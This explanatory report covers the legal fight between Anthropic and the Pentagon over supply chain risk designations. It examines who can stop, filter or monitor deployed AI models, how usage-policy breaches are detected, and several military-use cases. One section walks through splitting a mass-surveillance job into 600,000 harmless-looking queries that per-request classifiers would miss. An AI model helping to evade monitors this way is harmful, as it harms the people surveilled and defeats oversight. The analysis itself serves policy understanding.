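On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. The law behind that designation concerns an adversary that might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The court read this to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than rival models, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

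On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. Anthropic had repeated that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had already separated these issues at the hearing in May. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reported that he suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic could set a new red line openly by announcing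 it, adding it to the next contract and training the next version of Claude to follow it.

The majority read the law to cover such open changes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a lab that trains a model to refuse a targeting question could be manipulating the model to deny the Pentagon one of its functions, even if the lab had good intentions and told the Pentagon in advance.

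Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the majority made a contractor a certain risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its restrictions on a copy of Claude already in use, so the word "able" is a problem for the Pentagon's case there. The case is stronger for a future version, because Anthropic could try to train the restrictions into the model.

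The two courts' reasoning about control is compatible. Suppose the Pentagon installed a new Claude model in March 2025 and Anthropic decided a year later that Claude should not help choose bridges to bomb. An analyst who asked about a bridge the next morning would be using the same weights as before, and Anthropic could not change the answer. The California court described that situation. But if the Pentagon wanted a better model in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic was its only supplier, it would have to choose between Anthropic's new version and a model more than a year old. The D.C. Circuit was concerned with that choice. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

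The D.C. Circuit's point is strongest when the Pentagon has no good alternative, which was nearly the case when Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. Even then, the Pentagon could keep using an old version while it looked for another supplier. By Michael's account, it had moved most of its classified use off Claude about six months after the break. After replacing Anthropic, the Pentagon still depends on its suppliers for future versions, because OpenAI and xAI also train each new model themselves. It cannot determine those companies' intentions by inspecting the weights either.

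Open-weight models reduce this dependence because the Pentagon or an integrator can train them further without the lab. But this takes money and expertise, and the Pentagon would still rely on outside labs for the next major improvement unless it built its own model.

### When the lab runs the model

A lab has more ways to intervene when it hosts the model itself. Suppose the analyst used a service on the lab's own servers and got an answer about the bridges one morning. The lab could lower the threshold of a safety classifier at noon, and the same question might get no answer an hour later. The lab would not need to train a new model, send any files or wait for the Pentagon to test the change.

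The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time, as the California court noted. When Anthropic runs the service, it can also suspend a customer's account or retire an old model that the customer would prefer to keep.

The table compares Claude Gov on the Pentagon's classified systems with a model that a lab hosts itself. The entries for stopping and filtering Claude Gov are based on which organizations ran the servers and software.

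| Action | Claude Gov on a classified network | Model on the lab's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the running model | Cloud provider, Palantir or the Pentagon | Lab |
| Add or tighten a filter | Cloud provider or Palantir | Lab |
| Put a new version into use | Cloud provider and the Pentagon, after testing | Lab |
| Train the next version | Anthropic | Lab |
| Refuse to supply the next version | Anthropic | Lab |

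A model on a commercial cloud may not fit the last column. If AWS hosts Claude in an account that Anthropic cannot enter, AWS controls the servers, even though the customer reaches the model over the internet. But when Gemini runs in Google's own data centers, no separate company can stop Google from changing or withdrawing it.

A customer's contract can limit how the lab uses these powers. It could require notice before the lab changes the model, a fixed version for the length of an operation, or the government's approval before the lab tightens a filter. Google's reported promise to adjust Gemini's safety settings at the government's request gives the Pentagon a say over controls that Google operates. Google would still be technically able to make a change the Pentagon did not want, but the Pentagon could treat that as a breach of contract.

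OpenAI says it runs the safety classifiers itself in its arrangement for classified work, which would give it more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI may therefore be able to block a type of request on a live classified system without supplying a new model. Michael's original fear, that a lab could change a model's behavior in the middle of an operation, would then apply more to OpenAI's system than to Claude Gov. How quickly OpenAI could make such a change, and whether the Pentagon would have to approve it first, depends on parts of the agreement that are not public.

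## How could a breach of a usage policy be detected?

On the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic could not detect breaches of its usage policy on its own. It could not read the requests or see the results of the one safeguard that scored them. AWS, Palantir and the Pentagon were better placed to detect breaches, but no published term required any of them to tell Anthropic what they found. OpenAI says it has arranged to check for breaches itself, but the government redacted the part of the contract that might explain how.

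### Detection in ordinary commercial service

When a customer sends requests to a lab's own servers, safety classifiers can check each one as it arrives, but some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes the model will answer one. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests, which the lab has to compare to detect the campaign.

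Comparing requests requires storing them. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days. The change mainly affects organizations that had "zero data retention", meaning the supplier discarded their prompts and answers after processing them.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If the automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

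Many regulated companies found this storage hard to accept, so Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that leave the data with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that checks a rolling window of requests for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, or stolen login details. The requests can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Warnings go straight to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic needs to review them.

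OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, except that it also alerts the lab. The customer gets the full warning, while OpenAI learns the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

The difference matters if the customer is the one breaking the rules. A bank would want to know that a thief was using an employee's account. But if a military unit used Claude for something its commanders had approved and Anthropic had forbidden, Anthropic's system would send the warning to the military. OpenAI would at least learn that its software had flagged something, though it might need the customer's help to tell a real breach from a false alarm. Neither company's announcement mentions classified networks or lists surveillance among the things the software looks for.

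### What cloud providers can see

A cloud provider that runs a lab's model can use all the same methods. It can run classifiers, store prompts and have its staff review them. On the two largest services, the lab sees none of this material.

On Amazon Bedrock, the traffic AWS keeps to detect abuse depends on the model. According to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. Software checks them, and AWS staff may read any that a classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. If AWS suspects a violation, it can email the account holder for an explanation, and it can suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply.

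AWS keeps less data from some other Claude models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock does not store prompts sent to Claude Opus 4.8, for example, whatever settings the customer chooses. If someone used that model for a forbidden purpose, AWS would have no prompts to examine afterward.

When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, Anthropic required human review, so AWS told customers to select a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic. AWS has since made that setting a legacy option, no longer offers this sharing, and carries out the review itself. Anthropic can therefore require a review for misuse on Bedrock, but it doesn't see the prompts.

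AWS lists no general exemption for government customers. When AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1 for GovCloud on September 1, it noted that the extra storage and review policies apply to such models "wherever they're offered". AWS's page on how Bedrock differs in GovCloud also lists no exception for abuse monitoring. But individual customers can get exemptions. Anthropic decides which Claude customers qualify for zero data retention, and those eligible for its new safeguards program have it on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the end of 2026. Some government agencies may be among them, since Anthropic consulted public sector customers when it designed the program.

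Microsoft monitors its government customers less than its commercial ones. In the ordinary Azure cloud, Microsoft looks for patterns that suggest abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. Software usually does the first review, and authorized Microsoft employees can follow up. OpenAI has no access to the material. If Microsoft approves a customer for "modified abuse monitoring", it doesn't store that customer's prompts and answers or have employees review them, although software may still check requests as they arrive.

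In Azure Government, a separate cloud for US agencies and their contractors, Microsoft does not enable all of this monitoring for OpenAI's models. It doesn't specify which parts are missing, but it makes customers responsible for taking reasonable steps to detect violations themselves. Filters for harmful content remain on by default, and customers can apply to change them. In July 2025, Microsoft reported that none of the Azure OpenAI features then enabled in Azure Government stored customer data. If that is still true, a reviewer has no stored prompts to search.

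These rules may not apply to Maven on classified networks, because Bedrock in GovCloud is approved only up to Impact Level 5. The table shows who can examine prompts under the published arrangements and on Claude Gov.

| Service | What the operator keeps for abuse detection | Who may review it | Can the lab see prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, standard terms | All prompts and answers, 30 days | Approved Anthropic staff, mainly after a flag | Yes, through that review |
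| Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on Bedrock | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | AWS | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | No one | No |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | No |
| OpenAI models on commercial Azure | Samples of suspicious traffic | Microsoft | No |
| OpenAI models on Azure Government | Apparently nothing, as of July 2025 | Customer must detect misuse | No |
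| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Risk scores; storage of prompts not public | Not public | No |

### What the integrator can see

An integrator can know more than a cloud provider about what a request is for. Palantir's software assembles each request and receives the answer, so it could record both, along with the user's name. A cloud provider might see only Palantir's account and the text of the prompt.

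Cloud providers also offer tools that help detect breaches. One from Microsoft combines the results of its content checks into an abuse score for each user. It then shows a ranking of suspicious users to the model's administrator, which could be an integrator and which can decide what to do about them. The tool would be more useful against someone who repeatedly asked for obviously harmful content than against an analyst who made polite, professional requests that the contract prohibited.

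The government and Palantir have not published the contract terms that would show who may read Maven's records. Palantir's general terms make customers responsible for monitoring their own users' accounts. If the Maven contract does the same, Palantir might have the technical means to detect a breach without any duty to look for one.

### Claude Gov's risk scores

Claude Gov's only built-in monitoring safeguard recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" and noted that Anthropic lacked "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon used Claude.

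The court did not say who could see the scores. The cloud provider, Palantir and the Pentagon are the most likely candidates, because they ran the system. Any of them could have looked more closely at a prompt because it had a high score.

The scores would still have been a poor way to tell whether the Pentagon was complying with the contract. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, so a prompt about breaking into a foreign network might have scored high even though it was permitted. A request to match a list of Americans to their home addresses might have scored low even if it was part of a mass surveillance project.

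Amodei's public comments are consistent with the court's findings. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked him whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know.

### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment, its own safety software and its cleared staff offer better protection than a usage policy alone. The company says its classifiers will help it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It also says cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop", in addition to the engineers who help the government use the system.

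If this works as described, OpenAI will be able to see much more than Anthropic could. But how much more depends on details the announcement leaves out: whether alerts reach OpenAI's staff or stay on the government's network, whether the software keeps prompts so that it can compare them, and who is allowed to read them. The system may also have been unfinished in early March, when Fortune (2026) described the technical enforcement as something OpenAI "plans to build".

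OpenAI and the Pentagon would also have to agree on what counts as a breach. When a user on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercially available data on a large scale, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept (2026) called her answer false, citing a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently, or that OpenAI might have known its red lines were "fake".

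OpenAI's March revision addressed bought data, but other terms could cause the same problem. OpenAI might not build a classifier for a use that it assumed the law already prevented. If it interpreted a ban more broadly than the Pentagon did, its classifier would flag work that the Pentagon considered permitted.

The contract's "System Oversight" section might settle some of this, but it is fully redacted, and its title does not show who oversees whom. It could let OpenAI check how the Pentagon uses the model, or let the Pentagon check what OpenAI's software does. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those labs have less oversight. A similar section would probably appear in their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released.

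### What could cleared staff see, and whom could they tell?

A security clearance alone does not entitle someone to see classified information. The person also needs a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. An OpenAI engineer who helps one unit connect the model to a database might see that unit's requests while fixing a fault, but normally could not see what another unit was doing with the same model.

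A security clearance does not guarantee a model's developer access to prompts. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic could then support classified projects, but it still could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

The February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside military units, which may bring them closer to the users. Their job is to help government employees set up and use the system. They may learn about a breach by accident, but the released text does not ask them to look for one. They would also depend on the unit's cooperation every day, which could make them reluctant to report a breach. The safety researchers might be more independent. OpenAI says they will help improve its systems over time, but does not say whether they can inspect individual requests.

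If one of these engineers sees a set of requests that looks like surveillance of Americans, they could raise it with the unit's lawyers or the Pentagon official who manages the contract. Telling a manager at OpenAI would be harder, because the engineer may describe classified requests only to someone with the right clearance and a need to know.

An OpenAI executive without a clearance might learn that there was a problem but not what it was, and few companies would give up a major contract on that basis. This could make it difficult for OpenAI to use its main remedy, terminating the contract. OpenAI could prepare by getting clearances for some of its executives and lawyers. It could also agree with the Pentagon in advance on how its staff should report a suspected breach. The published parts of the agreement do not show whether it has done either.

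### Other ways a breach could come to light

An integrator could report a breach to the lab. Palantir, for example, knows both the lab's terms and the customer's system, so it may be the company best able to recognize one. But it has strong reasons to keep quiet, because the information may be classified and reporting a customer to a supplier could lose it business. Asking questions is also risky for the lab. The Pentagon cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

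The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates waste, fraud and misconduct in the department, can obtain classified records and question staff. But an inspector general mainly checks whether the department followed the law, its own rules and its contracts. If a lab's surveillance ban is in its agreement with Palantir but not in Palantir's contract with the Pentagon, a lawful surveillance project might breach the ban without breaking any of these. The department's own rules may not prohibit the project either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considered the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further.

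Whistleblowers have a similar problem. US law protects employees of defense contractors from retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, to an inspector general or a member of Congress, among others. But breaking a private company's usage policy is not necessarily a violation of law, so an employee who reported only that might not be protected. Intelligence agencies have separate whistleblower rules, and leaking classified information to a reporter can be a crime.

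Employees have still helped the public learn about military use. TechRadar reported that several OpenAI employees had revealed that the Pentagon used the company's models in 2023, when OpenAI's terms banned military use. The Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft, which had a license for OpenAI's technology, so the use may not have broken any promise the Pentagon had made. TechRadar published its report after OpenAI's February 2026 agreement, more than two years after the use and too late to stop any breach.

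Reporters can also reveal how a military uses a model without establishing whether that use broke the rules. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept. That description is not enough to tell whether the use violated Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because the answer would depend on what the model did and what people decided.

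Public records show even less about how the models are used, because they are mostly contracts, and some are becoming harder to find. Poulson reported that the Trump administration had begun phasing out anonymous access to the Federal Procurement Data System, which had been the main public source on more than $100 billion in military AI contracts.

| Channel | What it could reveal | Main obstacle |
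|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Suspicious prompts, if it stores them | Does not normally share them with the lab |
| Integrator | Prompts, users and the purpose of a project | Secrecy and its relationship with the customer |
| Cleared lab staff | Work by the units they support | Limited access, and limits on whom they can tell |
| Inspector general | Classified records and staff testimony | A lab's policy may not bind the department |
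| Whistleblower | The purpose of a project, from the inside | Uncertain legal protection |
| Press | Uses that no one has disclosed | Often late and incomplete |

### A surveillance task split into small pieces

Suppose a unit has legally bought location records for 200,000 phones and wants to know where each phone's owner lives, works and worships, but the contract for the model it uses bans all mass surveillance of Americans.

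A single request for 200,000 profiles might set off a classifier. A programmer in the unit instead writes a script that asks three short questions about each phone: which residential building is nearest to its nighttime coordinates, which businesses are at its weekday coordinates, and what kind of building stands at a place it visits every weekend. No question includes a name or a purpose, and a delivery company could reasonably ask any of them. The script puts the answers into a table with one row per phone.

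The job takes 600,000 requests, or 20,000 a day for 30 days. The model would process each one separately. A safeguard like Claude Gov's would probably give almost all of them low scores. Microsoft's ranking of users might also miss the pattern, because it is built from checks for harmful content.

How much a cloud provider could see would depend on what it stored. Under the rules for commercial Bedrock, AWS would keep nothing if the unit used Claude Opus 4.8. It would probably keep nothing from OpenAI's closed models either, because it stores only flagged requests for those models and these questions look harmless. If the unit used Claude Fable 5.1, AWS would keep every request for up to 30 days. Its software could then detect thousands of nearly identical questions about places in one city. But AWS would have to be looking for that pattern, and it might not be able to tell the surveillance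 project from a study of road traffic.

Under its own arrangement, OpenAI could find the pattern if its safety software stored and compared requests, but would probably miss it if its classifiers assessed each request separately. Anthropic would see nothing if the unit used Claude Gov on a classified network.

Palantir would see more than any other company if the unit did the work inside Palantir's software. The system would contain the location records, the script and the finished table, and a Palantir engineer who was allowed to open them could quickly work out what the project was for. If the unit ran the script elsewhere and used Palantir only to reach the model, Palantir would see little more than the questions and the account that sent them.

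The people in the unit would know the purpose from the start. Their lawyers might have approved the project, and the analysts might never have heard of the lab's ban. An analyst who objected could complain to the inspector general, but investigators might find that the purchase was lawful and that the ban was in a contract the Pentagon had never signed.

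## What have companies done when they suspected a breach?

In the cases documented so far, only Microsoft has cut off services to a military customer for breaking its rules. In September 2025, it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers for mass surveillance of Palestinians. In the other cases, the company turned down a request, reportedly asked its integrator a question, or made a public statement. Some of these cases may not have involved a breach.

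### The Maduro operation

On January 3, 2026, US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir (republished in To Vima, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story when it appeared on February 13, but two people with knowledge of the situation told Axios the same thing.

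It is less clear what Claude did. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but played no meaningful role in seizing Maduro. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up about 10 to 20 percent of a customized application, often to make the software easier to use. That is a rough figure for Palantir's work in general. No one has published what users asked Claude during the operation.

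The Journal noted that Anthropic's guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. But the Pentagon's version was looser and allowed intelligence work, so an analyst could probably have asked Claude to summarize reports on Maduro's movements without breaking its terms. A clear breach would have required something like Claude selecting and attacking targets with no human involved, and none of these reports alleges that.

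An Anthropic spokesman would not comment on whether any particular operation had used Claude. He said that all uses had to comply with Anthropic's policies and that the company worked closely with its partners to ensure this.

The two sides disagree about a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir soon after the raid. A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins. In the defense official's account, the executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved, worried that it might resist such uses of Claude, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

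A senior administration official gave a more pointed account in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, saying that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used in the raid. The official said the question implied that Anthropic might disapprove, because "people were shot" during the raid.

Anthropic called the account false. It said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception is fairly broad. If an Anthropic engineer had asked at a check-in how well Claude performed during the raid, Anthropic could call the question routine and technical, while a Palantir executive might hear a complaint. By March, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Anthropic had called the inquiry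 routine. The two sides may therefore agree that they talked and disagree mainly about what was meant.

Emil Michael said on the All-In podcast that he reacted by wondering what would happen if a guardrail or a refusal stopped the software during the next such raid and put troops at risk. He took this concern to Hegseth. Michael said the Pentagon's leaders then realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

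The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Michael declared under oath that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, in a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California named neither the operation nor the supplier in its ruling, but the description fits press accounts of the Maduro raid and Palantir.

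The court found that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. No one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took action against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation.

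The claim that Claude was used in the raid comes from several anonymous sources. The claim that the executive disapproved comes from officials who relayed the impression of someone at Palantir. There is no evidence that Anthropic tried to interfere.

Several people told Albergotti that the exchange led to a rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It probably worsened an existing dispute, because the two sides had been arguing over contract terms since the previous fall. Military planners now worried that they might rely on a company like Palantir and learn during an operation that a supplier's rules barred them from using the supplier's product. The Pentagon later cited the executive's question as one reason for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

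### Contractors who wanted Claude for surveillance

Anthropic had already angered the Trump administration by refusing requests that would have broken its usage policy. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic would not make an exception. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*, the restrictions affected agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

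These are civilian agencies, but they would have reached Claude through a contractor, much as the military does. The contractors told Anthropic what they wanted to do, so it did not need to detect anything. They wanted it to waive a term in its contracts, and it kept the term. The reports do not suggest that the contractors had already used Claude for surveillance, or that Claude had refused.

This kind of control works only if the contractor asks. The Decoder noted that the rules left room for interpretation, and a contractor that read the ban narrowly might see no need to ask. For example, it might decide that collecting one suspect's public social media posts was ordinary investigation, not surveillance. Contractors could also take the work to a lab with looser terms, though it is not publicly known whether any did.

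In September 2025, before the arguments over Maduro and the Pentagon's contract language, two senior officials told Albergotti that the refusals had deepened the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Trump's order may have allowed this, because it gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

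Central Command accessed Claude through Maven. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) goes further, describing a system that generates targets, ranks them by importance and helps match weapons to them. Neither account distinguishes what Claude did from what the other tools did.

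On the first day of the strikes, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. US officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame, according to Times reporting discussed on the radio program Science Friday. In June, the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

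Amodei discussed the strike in a Bloomberg interview that month. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, because Anthropic has no access to the Pentagon's use of its models. But he said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. The company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it.

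The Next Web found these statements hard to reconcile, since Amodei could not know that the military had followed the principle if he did not know how it had used Claude. This criticism is partly right. Amodei may have relied on general knowledge that a person orders each strike when the military uses Maven. That would give him good reason to think someone approved this strike, but he still would not know whether that person checked the target properly.

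The campaign's pace makes this a real concern. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular decision, because many teams were presumably working at once and had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Still, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

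Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, worried that some officers would use the time AI can save them to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked.

Even if Claude contributed to the strike, that would not necessarily have been a breach. Suppose an old database still listed the school as part of the naval compound. If an analyst asked Claude for every building in the compound, Claude included the school, and an officer approved the list after checking it against the same database, Claude would have helped cause the deaths. But a human would have made the final decision, so the ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have applied. Anthropic's other known restrictions also ruled out certain kinds of use, so a disastrous mistake within a permitted use would not have breached them.

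Anthropic does not appear to have announced any investigation or change in response to the strike. Amodei told Bloomberg that he supported making the US military more effective, and that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers."

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In Israel, the company under scrutiny was Microsoft, the cloud provider. It supplied the Ministry of Defense with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, under its standard commercial terms. Microsoft ran many of these services in its own data centers, so it could switch them off.

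In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). By March 2024, the military's use of AI from the two companies had risen to nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which analysts could check against the military's own targeting systems.

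Errors in this work could be serious. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can produce text that no one said. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the article does not link those mistakes to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI responded that it had no partnership with Israel's military, which was consistent with the reporting because the military bought the models from Microsoft. OpenAI's policies barred customers from using its products to harm people, but by then also allowed some national security work. Mednick and colleagues did not report OpenAI taking any steps to investigate or restrict the military's use of the models.

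Microsoft investigated after employees and members of the public raised concerns. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. But Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

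On August 6, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published much more specific allegations. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The system let officers play back and analyze the calls of an entire population. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints The Guardian's reporting, the recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center. Sources in the unit said its ambition was to store "a million calls an hour".

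Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company confirmed that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not say whether the disabled services included OpenAI's models.

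The reviewers did not open the ministry's files because Microsoft's privacy commitments prohibited it. They relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. These can show that a customer is storing thousands of terabytes in a certain country, but the volume alone does not reveal whether the files are phone calls or satellite images. Smith thanked The Guardian and said some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

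The first review had also looked at documents and interviewed staff, but found no violation. One likely reason for the different result is that The Guardian had told the second team which unit, kind of data and country to look for.

Microsoft's cutoff came seven weeks after The Guardian's article, but Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft may therefore have ended its own involvement without stopping the surveillance.

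Lawfare described Microsoft's decision as a sign that private companies, as well as governments, may use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Anthropic had no kill switch on the Pentagon's classified systems.

Others thought Microsoft had done too little. The company kept working with the ministry, including on cybersecurity. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter to Microsoft in which it, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups called on the company to suspend any business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

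### What Microsoft did next

In 2026, Microsoft extended the investigation to its Israeli subsidiary. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that a team from headquarters went to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the Ministry of Defense. The team was also looking at how units other than Unit 8200 used Microsoft's systems. Headquarters suspected that the subsidiary's managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used them. If that is true, it may help explain why the first review found nothing.

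Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left at the end of May. Several managers in its governance department also left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) credits Haimovich with strong growth and says his next step is a new career in technology. Microsoft declined to respond to Globes' account, which relies partly on unnamed sources.

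Microsoft then published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed since September. Before releasing the report, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. The report does not include the ministry's answer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticized the report for leaving out the staff departures and noted that no one had examined the contents of the military's data.

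The company also promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, and to look again at existing ones when circumstances change, such as when a project grows or a war begins. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously through an internal website.

Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The report does not explain what prompted the review. One possible problem is that an employee with an Israeli clearance could learn about a forbidden use and be legally unable to tell headquarters.

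Most of these measures would help Microsoft learn about misuse from people and contracts, without looking at customers' files. They might have worked in the case of Unit 8200. The project began after a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The Guardian reported that Microsoft had worked with the unit to move the intelligence data to Azure, so some Microsoft employees probably knew enough to raise questions years before the newspaper's article.

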